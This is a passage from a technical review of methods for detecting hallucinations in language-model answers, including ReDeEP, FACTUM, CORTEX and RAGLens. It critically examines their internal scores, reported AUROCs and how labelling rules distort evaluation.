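| SAS and PRD | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| SAS, PRD and surface cues | 0.833 | 0.522 | 0.851 | 0.530 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector catches at its chosen cut-off. SAS performs almost identically on the two models, which is a point in its favour. PRD is close to useless alone, but adding it to SAS raises AUROC by 0.03 on Llama-2 and 0.04 on Qwen2.5. Adding the surface cues gives the largest gain, 0.18 on each model. This is slightly more than the gain from SAS and PRD together over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

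The results don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that effective detection rests on the combination of PRD and SAS, with the surface cues refining it. Testing this would require a detector that uses only the six cues, and neither the main tables nor the appendix includes one. The internal scores would add nothing if the cues alone reached 0.83, but they would matter a great deal if the cues alone reached 0.70. The existing figures fit both possibilities, though they do show that the two internal scores make a weak detector without the cues.

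The full detector is also far from reliable in absolute terms. On Llama-2 it caught about 52% of the hallucinated answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. On Qwen2.5 those figures were 55% and 40%. Both results are much better than chance, since the precision of the near-random baselines suggests that only about 13% of Llama-2's test answers and 6% of Qwen2.5's were hallucinated. The 13% is nearly double the 7% implied for the development set. A switch from the F1 rule to strict exact match could explain the increase, and would fit the description of the detector's labels.

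Li and colleagues report that their detector beats six baselines, but several of these are weak. According to the appendix, three of them compare the answer with the question, although the main text describes them as comparing the answer with the reference. One of the three checks whether the question and answer contradict each other, but a question like "What type of film is Six Shooter?" asserts nothing that an answer could contradict. Another baseline takes the highest probability the model gave to any token in the answer and caps it at 0.95. Most short answers probably contain a token above that level, which would give nearly all of them the same score. The baseline's AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.500, which is consistent with this.

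Even so, one of these baselines outperformed the internal scores on Llama-2. "Embedding divergence", which uses a small separate text model to measure how far the answer is from the question, had an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.657 for SAS and PRD together. The baseline uses neither the triples nor Llama-2's hidden states, so some property of the answer's wording was enough to outperform the two scores combined. On Qwen2.5 the result was reversed, with 0.490 for the baseline and 0.673 for the two scores.

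### How labelling errors distort a detector's score

The surface cues might work because wrong answers look different from right ones, or because the label depends partly on length. As the list examples showed, a longer list can change the label even when every item on it is right. The detector receives the answer's length and number of commas, so it could learn which answers fail the F1 threshold rather than which are false.

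Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors unrelated to the detectors' scores pull every AUROC toward 0.5 but leave the ranking of detectors intact, apart from chance variation. They also proved that label errors can raise or lower a particular detector's AUROC and change the ranking when the same property, such as length, influences both the errors and the detector's score.

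Random label errors alone can greatly lower the measured AUROC when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80, 7% of answers are hallucinated, and 5% of all labels are wrong at random. Most of the wrong labels fall on good answers because there are more of them, so about 41% of the answers labelled hallucinated are fine. The formula of Santilli and colleagues then gives a measured AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.77 if good and hallucinated answers were equally common. The 0.63 for SAS may therefore understate how well it detects real errors. The 0.83 for the full detector could be too low for the same reason, or too high because of the shared influence of length.

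Santilli and colleagues also tested the effect by comparing eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, changing only the labelling rule. One of their seven rules was F1 with a threshold of 0.3, which the study of MetaQA also used. The ranking of the methods changed from rule to rule. Detectors that only counted the words or characters in an answer were competitive under rules based on word overlap, but came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had also labelled, the model judges agreed best with the human annotators, and most of the overlap rules agreed poorly.

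*The Illusion of Progress* gives figures for a similar comparison. It labels the same answers once with ROUGE-L, an overlap measure like F1 that also takes word order into account, and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The threshold for ROUGE-L is again 0.3. These are the AUROCs of five detectors for answers by Mistral-7B to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries:

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Model-judge labels |
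|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | How many dimensions the hidden states spread over | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | How much hidden states vary between repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |

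Length ranks first of the five under one label and fourth under the other, while semantic entropy moves from last to first. The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, calculated by dividing the decrease by the lower of the two values. Dividing by the original value of 0.852 gives a drop of 31%, which is still large.

Most of this is due to the labels. Mistral answered 7.8% of the questions correctly when scored by ROUGE-L and 39.0% when scored by the judge. It often answered in full sentences despite an instruction to be brief, so ROUGE-L marked many correct answers as hallucinated because they were long. Any detector that responds to length then appears to work well, including the two that use hidden states. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Li and colleagues do not report how SAS correlates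 with length.

The distortion on MetaQA is probably smaller, because the prompt requires answers that contain only entity names. When *The Illusion of Progress* added five examples of short answers to the prompt, ROUGE-L and the judge gave Llama-3.1 nearly the same accuracy on NQ-Open, at 28.1% and 29.2%. The gap between the two labels in eRank's average AUROC on that model was then only 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the examples. Short examples don't remove the problem, though. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of answer length still fell from 0.879 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.664 with the judge's labels.

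A researcher could also exploit the disagreement between labels by choosing the labelling rule that favours their detector. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, gave each detector the rule that suited it best and counted how often it then ranked among the top three. The share of top-three rankings rose from 12.5% to 50% for a detector based on the least probable token in the answer, and from 31% to 56% for answer length. They recommend averaging the AUROC across several model judges. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation in the estimate.

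### Model judges as labels

Recent detector studies often use a model judge, and the evidence mostly supports this. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six groups of hallucination measures on the output of 37 language models. Many did not match human judgement, and GPT-4 evaluation performed best overall. In the human check in *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge's agreement with people was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. But the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers.

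Judges also make errors, and these too can lean in one direction. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 answers and reports 95.3% agreement. The judge accepted only 0.5% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The true error rate may be higher, since the researchers first discarded answers that the judge labeled hallucinated on one pass and factual on the next.

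A judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, then gave the same answers to seven model judges. One prompt told the judges to count anything missing from the short reference answer as a hallucination. Another told them to count only contradictions and false statements. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, wrongly rejecting 28 with the first and 24 with the second. A judge with the first prompt penalises correct answers for adding true details, much as F1 does.

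Valjakka and colleagues also searched for the ROUGE-L threshold that agreed best with the human labels. It was between 0.03 and 0.07 for the three models they tested, far below the customary 0.3, and even then the agreement was only moderate. The right threshold depends on how long the answers are, so it can't be carried over from one dataset to another. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses an F1 threshold of 0.5 on SQuAD and describes it as a proxy for that dataset rather than a universal definition of hallucination.

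Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, leaves such answers out of its main results. Li and colleagues' rule counts a refusal as hallucinated because it shares no words with the reference. A refusal also looks quite different from a list of film titles, so a detector could easily identify it from surface cues. If Llama-2 refused often, detecting refusals would also have contributed to the gain from 0.66 to 0.83, though it has little to do with detecting false statements.

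MetaQA would allow better labels than F1 or a model judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, and each MetaQA answer is a list of entities from a known database. A program could split the model's output at each "ans:" prefix and look up every entity in the reference list. "Cobra, Red Sonja, Titanic" would then count as two correct films and one invented one, and "Brad Dourif" would no longer be marked correct when the answer is Brad Pitt. Repeating the detector experiment with these labels, and adding a detector that receives only the six surface cues, would show how much SAS helps to find wrong answers.

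## Attention to documents versus stored knowledge: the ReDeEP scores

The Semantic Alignment Score needs a list of triples, which Li and colleagues chose using the reference answer. ReDeEP, an earlier detector, avoids this by using the model's own attention to select the text for comparison. Sun and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with two scores, which much of the later research either reuses or disputes. One score is meant to measure how much an answer draws on the retrieved documents, and the other how much it draws on parametric (stored) knowledge. Sun and colleagues expected hallucinated answers to draw less on the documents and more on stored knowledge than truthful ones.

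### The External Context Score and the Parametric Knowledge Score

The External Context Score (ECS) has a separate value for each attention head. For each answer token *n*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Among the document tokens, find the 10% to which the head gives the most attention.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states of those tokens: *e* = mean of *x*(*j*)
3. Take the cosine between this average and the answer token's own last-layer state: ECS = cos(*e*, *x*(*n*))

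The head's score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

A head affects the score only through which tokens it attends to, not through what it adds to the answer token's state. Two heads that attend to the same tokens therefore get the same score, even if one copies them forward and the other contributes almost nothing. The score also has the same cosine-similarity weaknesses as SAS.

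The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) has a separate value for each layer. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the feed-forward layer, which gives two probability distributions over the next word, *P* and *Q*. PKS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) ln(*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) ln(*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*))

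Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums run over all words *w*. The divergence is zero if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69).

PKS measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, but not whether the change is toward the evidence or away from it. In the earlier question about *Country Strong*, the right answer was James Canter and the model wrote "Tim McGraw". If the logit lens gives "James" 0.6 and "Tim" 0.4 before a layer, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the divergence is 0.086. If the layer instead corrects the error, moving the prediction from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is again 0.086 because the formula is symmetric. PKS reflects stored knowledge only if feed-forward layers do little besides add that knowledge.

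The detector combines the scores for each token:

suspicion = α × (sum of PKS over chosen layers) − β × (sum of ECS over chosen heads)

Sun and colleagues describe this as a regression, but they fixed α at 1 and used validation data to choose β, the number of heads and the number of layers. The choices vary widely. On RAGTruth, the best settings were one head and ten layers for Llama-2 7B, but three heads and 30 layers for Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 8B has only 32 layers, so nearly all of them count as "knowledge" layers, although the theory concerns the later ones.

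A version that needs less computation works on chunks of text. It pairs each chunk of the answer with the document chunk that receives the most attention, then compares the two using a separate text-embedding model. This version of ECS does not use the language model's hidden states.

### RAGTruth and its human labels

The main test of ReDeEP uses the *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts. Six models answered each prompt: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. The three tasks were answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarising a news article.

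Two annotators read each response and marked every hallucinated span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third review dealt with larger disagreements. The labels apply a strict standard of faithfulness. In one example, the passage recommends a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30. A model wrote that 20 to 32 weeks gives the best pictures, and the annotators marked this as an evident conflict. True details also count as hallucinations if the source does not contain them, although a separate tag lets researchers exclude these cases.

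RAGTruth is still used as a test set, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), although its labels are imperfect. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) examined 40 responses that their detector had misclassified and attributed most of the errors to incorrect labels or poor source documents.

A larger problem for detector studies is that the three tasks have very different hallucination rates:

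| Task | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 86% | 95% |
| Question answering | 52% | 40% |
| News summaries | 46% | 31% |

A detector could therefore do well on the pooled data just by recognising the task. If it gave every business description the same high score, every answer to a question a medium score and every summary a low one, its AUROC on the full collection would be 0.69 for Llama-2 7B and 0.79 for Llama-2 13B. It would achieve this without any information about individual responses.

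### Differences between truthful and hallucinated responses

Sun and colleagues first compared the average scores of truthful and hallucinated responses by Llama-2 7B. ECS was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The gap tended to be larger in heads whose weights scored higher on a measure of token copying (correlation 0.41). PKS was higher for hallucinated responses, most clearly in the later layers.

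The count of 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it looks because the heads are not independent tests. Every head's score uses the same last-layer state of the answer token. If that state is generally closer to the document in truthful responses, almost any choice of document tokens will give those responses a higher score.

Differences between tasks may also contribute to the gap. Business descriptions make up 48% of Llama-2 7B's hallucinated responses in the full collection but 13% of its truthful ones. These descriptions are generated from structured data full of field names and brackets, which may well have lower cosine similarity to ordinary prose. Repeating the comparison within each task would show how much of the gap remains.

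Sun and colleagues concluded that the model usually finds the relevant text but loses it later. They got their figure of 77.5% by giving GPT-4o the part of the document with the highest average attention, together with the annotators' explanation of the error, and asking whether this text could support the existence of a conflict.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. It has no comparison figure for randomly chosen parts of the document, which GPT-4o might also have accepted fairly often. The question also makes sense only when a response contradicts the source. Niu and colleagues found that baseless information was considerably more common than conflict, and a baseless claim may have no relevant passage for the model to attend to. Sun and colleagues suggest that the information is lost because other heads suppress the copied words, but they did not test this.

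Another comparison in ReDeEP raises doubts about PKS. PKS was lower in truthful responses to prompts that the model could also answer correctly without documents than in hallucinated responses. ReDeEP takes this as support for its account, but if PKS measured the use of stored knowledge, one might expect it to be high when the model has the relevant knowledge. The result fits equally well with the idea that PKS is high when the model is still revising its prediction in the later layers, for whatever reason. A better test would compare truthful responses where the model has prior knowledge of the answer with truthful responses where it doesn't.

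### Detection results

These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth. The single-score columns use the token version.

| Model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | ECS alone | PKS alone | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.729 (RAGAS) |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.809 (SEP) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.709 (SAPLMA) |

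RAGAS breaks a response into short claims and uses another language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to check each claim against the documents. SEP and SAPLMA are probes on hidden states.

The better version of ReDeEP has the highest AUROC for every model, leading by 0.017 and 0.016 on the two Llama-2 models and by 0.043 on Llama-3. The Llama-2 leads are small, since an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02 on RAGTruth's 450 test responses per model. Most of the performance comes from ECS, since adding PKS raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On Llama-2 13B, recognising the task alone could account for much of the result.

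The lead is clearer on Dolly, a second dataset that covers question answering, summarising and information extraction. There the chunk version beat the strongest baseline by 0.03 to 0.12, but the token version did worse than the strongest baseline on two of the three models.

Some of the published baselines look unreliable. The results for three uncertainty measures are identical for Llama-2 7B and 13B on nearly every metric, which suggests a copying error. One of the three is length-normalised entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is across several sampled answers. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.591 for it on both models, while Yeh and colleagues obtained 0.696 and 0.768.

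The ReDeEP results themselves held up well when Yeh and colleagues re-ran the method. They obtained 0.727, 0.806 and 0.750 on the same three models, and 0.762 on Mistral-7B. The method did not transfer as well to HalluRAG, a dataset of free-form answers to questions:

| Model | ReDeEP | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.787 | 0.919 |

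A general measure of uncertainty, which makes no attempt to separate documents from memory, therefore worked better on all three models.

Yeh and colleagues also object that a correlation with hallucination does not show that ECS and PKS measure the use of context and stored knowledge. They propose testing such scores on cases where it is clear in advance which score should be higher. For example, a measure of context use should be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. Their own measure, LUMINA's context score, is how much the next-word distribution changes when the retrieved documents are replaced with random ones. It passes both tests. These tests are a useful minimum, but many scores that merely respond to the presence or type of a document could also pass them.

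Scores from one model can also detect errors in another model's answers. *InterpDetect* calculates ECS and PKS on financial questions with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and reports that the resulting classifiers also work on answers by GPT-4.1-mini. This is useful because users cannot read the hidden states of a closed model. But it makes the usual interpretation harder to defend, because Qwen3's hidden states cannot show what GPT-4.1-mini attended to or remembered. Here the scores must reflect some relationship between the finished answer and the documents, as Qwen3 processes them.

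### Interventions on heads and feed-forward layers

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues changed parts of Llama-2 7B and measured the effect on the model's loss for truthful responses. The loss rises when the model assigns a response a lower probability.

In its attention experiment, ReDeEP replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers, so that the heads attended to arbitrary tokens. The control did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. In the feed-forward experiment, ReDeEP multiplied the outputs of the five layers most closely associated with hallucination by ten, and the control did the same to neighbouring layers. In both experiments, the loss rose more than in the control.

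This is good evidence that the selected parts matter more than their neighbours for producing truthful text, but not that they cause hallucinations. The loss on a truthful response may rise because the model now gives a higher probability to a false statement, different wording, a refusal or nonsense. A tenfold increase also pushes the hidden states far outside their normal range, and amplifying a layer whose output is already large will probably disrupt the model more, regardless of what the layer stores.

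A stronger test would include hallucinated responses. If the selected feed-forward layers promote hallucination, amplifying them should make a hallucinated response more probable relative to a truthful response to the same prompt. If amplification just disrupts the model generally, it would tend to make both responses less probable.

Sun and colleagues come closer to such a test with AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), which adjusts the model's computation while it generates an answer, without changing any weights. AARF calculates the suspicion score for each new token. If the score is above a threshold, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. It multiplies their outputs by 5 and 0.2 respectively on RAGTruth, and by 2 and 0.5 on Dolly.

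GPT-4o then compared each AARF answer with the unmodified model's answer and chose the more truthful one. Sun and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". However, the judge's instructions named the answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and put the AARF answer first. Hiding the names and randomising the order would have removed these two possible sources of bias.

Niu and colleagues also found that longer responses generally contain more hallucinated spans, so a method that shortens answers could score better in such comparisons without making better use of the evidence. And because AARF changes attention heads and feed-forward layers together, a success would not show which change caused it. Guo and colleagues' attention experiment, described at the start, is more convincing in this respect because it measured accuracy directly, although the gain was only five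 percentage points.

### Adding semantic entropy

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, keeps the structure of ReDeEP but replaces both scores. The motivation is that two responses with the same meaning can have different wording and therefore very different ReDeEP scores. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how evenly the probability spreads over the groups:

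SE = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the total probability of group *C*. If every answer means the same thing, semantic entropy (SE) is zero. Sampling is slow, so Wang trains probes to estimate SE from a single hidden state.

The new context score is the current token's estimated uncertainty minus the average for the document tokens that a head attends to, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of those document tokens' estimates. The new knowledge score is the absolute change in estimated uncertainty across a feed-forward layer. Neither score compares content. An answer token and a document token can have the same estimated uncertainty but concern completely different things, so the context score measures grounding even less directly than ECS does.

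The reported gains are small and uneven:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: SEReDeEP | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: SEReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.712 |

Wang claims that accuracy improves by 3% to 10% over ReDeEP, but the published accuracies rise by at most 2.8 percentage points and fall in one of the six comparisons. ReDeEP's AUROC with Mistral on RAGTruth is 0.699 in Wang's results and 0.762 in those of Yeh and colleagues, a larger difference than any gain from semantic entropy.

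Wang also added noise to the attention weights and switched off eight random feed-forward layers, and found that the hallucination scores changed. Some change was almost inevitable, because the scores are computed from states that these parts help produce. The experiment does not show whether the answers became more or less faithful.

### Tracing each sentence to its sources

A head can attend strongly to a passage without that passage affecting the answer much. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, therefore use relevance propagation, which works backward through the network and divides the credit for each generated token among the earlier tokens. The total credit stays constant from layer to layer. They turn these token-level values into a graph of text fragments:

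1. Split the prompt and the answer into fragments, mostly sentences or lines.
2. Keep only content words, such as nouns, verbs, names and negations.
3. For each answer fragment, average the credit that its content words give to each earlier token.
4. Score each earlier fragment by its highest-scoring content word, and link the answer fragment to the top-scoring ones.

A small language model then classifies each answer fragment as hallucinated or not, based on the fragment and those linked to it. If the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a threshold, the method flags the whole answer.

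Hu and colleagues report that hallucinated fragments depend more on what the model has already written and less on the documents. This complicates the contrast between documents and stored knowledge, because the answer's own earlier text is a third source, which the model also reads through attention. A false statement can follow from an earlier false one without the feed-forward layers adding anything new.

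The method reached an F1 of 76.6% on answers by Llama-2 7B, compared with 73.5% for an earlier method that also uses relevance propagation. Flagging every answer would give 68.0%. The counts of truthful and hallucinated answers exactly match those in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so differences between tasks cannot have inflated the result. On Llama-2 13B, F1 was 81.8%, but Hu and colleagues describe precision and recall for that model in terms of correct answers. If F1 was also calculated for correct answers, accepting every answer would give 75%.

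The tables do not include ReDeEP, and its published F1 covers all three tasks, so the two methods cannot be ranked. It is also unclear how much the internal graph contributes, because the small language model reads the text of the linked fragments and started from a model already trained to judge whether one text supports another. Linking each answer fragment to fragments selected by a simple text search instead would show whether tracing the network's computations is worth the considerable extra computation.

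### Citation errors and the role of feed-forward layers

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) challenge the simple picture most directly in *FACTUM*, a study of citations. They gave two Llama models up to 15 documents and asked for a report with a source number after each sentence. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the cited document did not support the sentence, even when another document did. Llama-3.1 70B labeled the citations, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human assessors on 100 citations (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

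FACTUM calculates four scores at the token for the source number:

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Cosine between the token's last-layer state and the attention-weighted average of the document tokens' last-layer states |
| Attention to the first token | Share of a head's attention that goes to the start of the text |
| Parametric force | Length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds |
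| Pathway alignment | Cosine between the vector that attention adds and the vector that the feed-forward layer adds |

Dassen and colleagues criticise ECS for including the whole prompt, but the published formula uses only document tokens. Their objection to PKS is stronger, because PKS depends on the logit lens, which is not always a reliable guide to what a hidden state contains. Parametric force avoids the logit lens, but it measures the length of the vector a layer adds, which can be large when the predicted word barely changes and small when it changes completely.

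Correct citations had higher parametric force in both models. One would expect the opposite if strong feed-forward activity meant that memory was overriding the documents. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses its stored knowledge to confirm what it has read. A source's number depends on the order of the documents in the prompt, which the model cannot have learned in training, so a simpler explanation may be that strong feed-forward activity at that token is part of processing the retrieved documents. If so, the length of a feed-forward update is a poor measure of parametric knowledge.

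The other patterns are less stable. On the smaller model, correct citations had higher contextual and pathway alignment. On the larger one, the direction of both differences depended on which of three classifiers the researchers used. Dassen and colleagues conclude that the strategy for correct citation changes with model size, but two models and one inconsistent pattern are not enough to establish this.

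The detection results also need caution. In a 2026 replication, Semmar and Sanjuan, in *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, tested the same two Llama models and two Ministral models. The table gives AUROCs for the Llama models, using logistic regression for the original combined scores:

| Detector | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECS and PKS | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| FACTUM, original | 0.715 | 0.737 |
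| FACTUM, repeated by Semmar and Sanjuan | 0.571 | 0.529 |

In the original study, FACTUM clearly beat the ReDeEP scores. The headline gain of 37.5% comes from the larger model, where ECS and PKS performed close to chance and perplexity was the stronger baseline. Semmar and Sanjuan describe the trends as largely reproducible on Llama, but their AUROCs for that model are only slightly above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. On the two Ministral models, the AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.477.

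The original result may have been partly due to chance, because the larger model produced only 107 hallucinated citations, while a single attention-based score provides 1,024 candidate features per citation. But the replication may also contain errors, since its tables repeat the same perplexity result for three models. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the link between parametric force and correct citations is a reason to doubt that feed-forward activity simply means reliance on memory, but it is not a dependable way to detect errors.

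## Trained detectors that compare hidden states with and without documents

ReDeEP and FACTUM look for the documents' influence within a single run of the model. CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues introduced in June 2026, instead compares the hidden states for each token of a finished answer with and without the documents. It trains a classifier on labelled tokens to learn which kinds of drift between the two states accompany hallucination. The classifier receives the whole vector of changes, so it can use the drift's direction as well as its size.

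### How CORTEX scores each token

CORTEX reads the answer with an open-weight model, whichever model wrote it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the question, documents and answer through the model, then run the question and answer without the documents. For each answer token *i*, subtract the two last-layer states: *d*(*i*) = *h*(with) − *h*(without)
2. Add up the differences of the earlier answer tokens *j*, weighted by the attention *a*(*i*, *j*) that token *i* gives them in the run with documents: *m*(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) *d*(*j*)
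3. Subtract this from the token's own difference, which leaves the contextual residual: *c*(*i*) = *d*(*i*) − *m*(*i*)
4. Give *d*(*i*) and *c*(*i*) to a small neural network, which returns a hallucination score *s*(*i*) between 0 and 1.
5. Smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens.

The second and third steps deal with tokens that the documents support only indirectly. Suppose the documents state that a shop opened in 1998 and closed in 2008, and the answer is "It opened in 1998 and closed in 2008, so it traded for ten years." The word "ten" does not appear in the documents. Both runs contain the earlier part of the answer, so the model can work out "ten" from the two dates without the documents, and removing the documents changes its state very little. "Ten" may therefore look invented if judged by *d* alone.

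For example, suppose each difference has two entries. The tokens "1998" and "2008" both have *d* = (2, 0), and "ten" has *d* = (0.3, 0.1). If "ten" gives 30% of its attention to each date, then *m* = (1.2, 0) and *c* = (−0.9, 0.1). An invented token might have the same *d* as "ten" but attend to earlier words that the documents did not affect. It would then have *m* = (0, 0) and *c* = (0.3, 0.1), so the classifier can tell the two tokens apart.

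The subtraction in step 3 adds no information, because a network that receives *d* and *c* can recover *m*. The detector benefits from *m* itself, which indicates whether the words a token relies on depended on the documents. However, it may miss wrong conclusions drawn from supported facts. If the answer said "twelve years", the wrong token would attend to the same two dates as the right one and might have nearly the same *d* and *c*. Furumai and colleagues do not report separately how well CORTEX catches such errors.

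The last step reflects the way people annotate hallucinations, which they usually mark as spans of several words. CORTEX considers every possible sequence of labels for the answer and gives each a weight:

weight = product of all φ(*i*) × product of all ρ(*i*, *i*+1)

Here φ(*i*) is *s*(*i*) if the sequence labels token *i* hallucinated and 1 − *s*(*i*) if not. The factor ρ is *p* if two neighbours have the same label and 1 − *p* if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the share of total weight held by sequences that label it hallucinated. With *p* at 0.993, each change of label divides a sequence's weight by about 142. If three tokens score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, the middle score rises to 0.87.

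To score a whole answer, CORTEX takes the highest token score, with weaker smoothing (*p* = 0.93).

### SAPLMA, a probe on one layer

Furumai and colleagues compare CORTEX mainly with two other trained detectors, SAPLMA and RAGLens. Both use only the run with documents.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, designed SAPLMA, a classifier that judges whether a statement is true. It takes the hidden state of the statement's last token at one layer and passes it through a network with three small hidden layers. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original experiments. With Llama-2 7B, on topics absent from its training, SAPLMA was 83% accurate using the middle layer and 73% accurate using the last layer. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true gave about 54% accuracy.

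Servedio and colleagues also point out that many of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". On 245 sentences generated by another model, OPT-6.7b, accuracy in the reproduction was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer.

The SAPLMA experiments used no retrieved documents. In RAG, the documents come before the answer in the prompt, so the hidden state can reflect them, but SAPLMA does not separate their effect from everything else in the state.

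### RAGLens and sparse autoencoders

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced RAGLens, which first translates each hidden state into features that are easier to interpret. A single entry of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

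*h* ≈ *b* + *z*(1)*v*(1) + *z*(2)*v*(2) + … + *z*(*K*)*v*(*K*)

The vectors *v* are the learned directions, *b* is a constant, and almost all the numbers *z* are zero for any given token. The dictionary for Llama-2 7B has about 131,000 features, 32 times the dimension of the hidden state, and at most 192 are active at once. Training an autoencoder needs no hallucination labels. Researchers infer afterwards what a feature represents from the words on which it is most active.

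RAGLens takes the highest value of each feature across the answer and keeps the 1,000 features that carry the most information about the label. It then adds up their effects:

log-odds of hallucination = β + *f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(1000)

Each *f* is a learned function of one feature, so a user can see which features raised the score and at which words.

On RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 for answers by Llama-2 7B and 0.896 for Llama-2 13B, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP, which learns much less from labels. With Llama-2 7B, RAGLens also scored well within each task (0.884 for question answering, 0.845 for business descriptions and 0.819 for summaries), so its overall score did not depend on recognising the task. Transfer between tasks was uneven. RAGLens reached 0.825 on question answering after training on summaries, but only 0.539 on summaries after training on business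 descriptions.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the evidence while keeping the answer fixed. They tested a feature of Llama-3.1 8B that is active on precise numbers that the evidence does not support. In one case, a news article stated that eligibility for a medal had been renewed "retroactive to January 1", and the answer added the year 2021. The feature was strongly active on that date. Its activity dropped when the researchers changed the article to say January 1, 2021, but stayed high when they changed the year to 2023. Because the answer stayed the same, its wording cannot explain the difference. This is direct evidence that the feature responds to a mismatch with the evidence, but it comes from one feature and three cases that the researchers selected because the feature was active in them.

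The autoencoder seems to matter more for interpretation than for accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues instead used the raw hidden states of Llama-2 7B and kept many dimensions, detection was about as good. The sparse features did better only when the detector was limited to a few of them.

### The HalluRAG dataset

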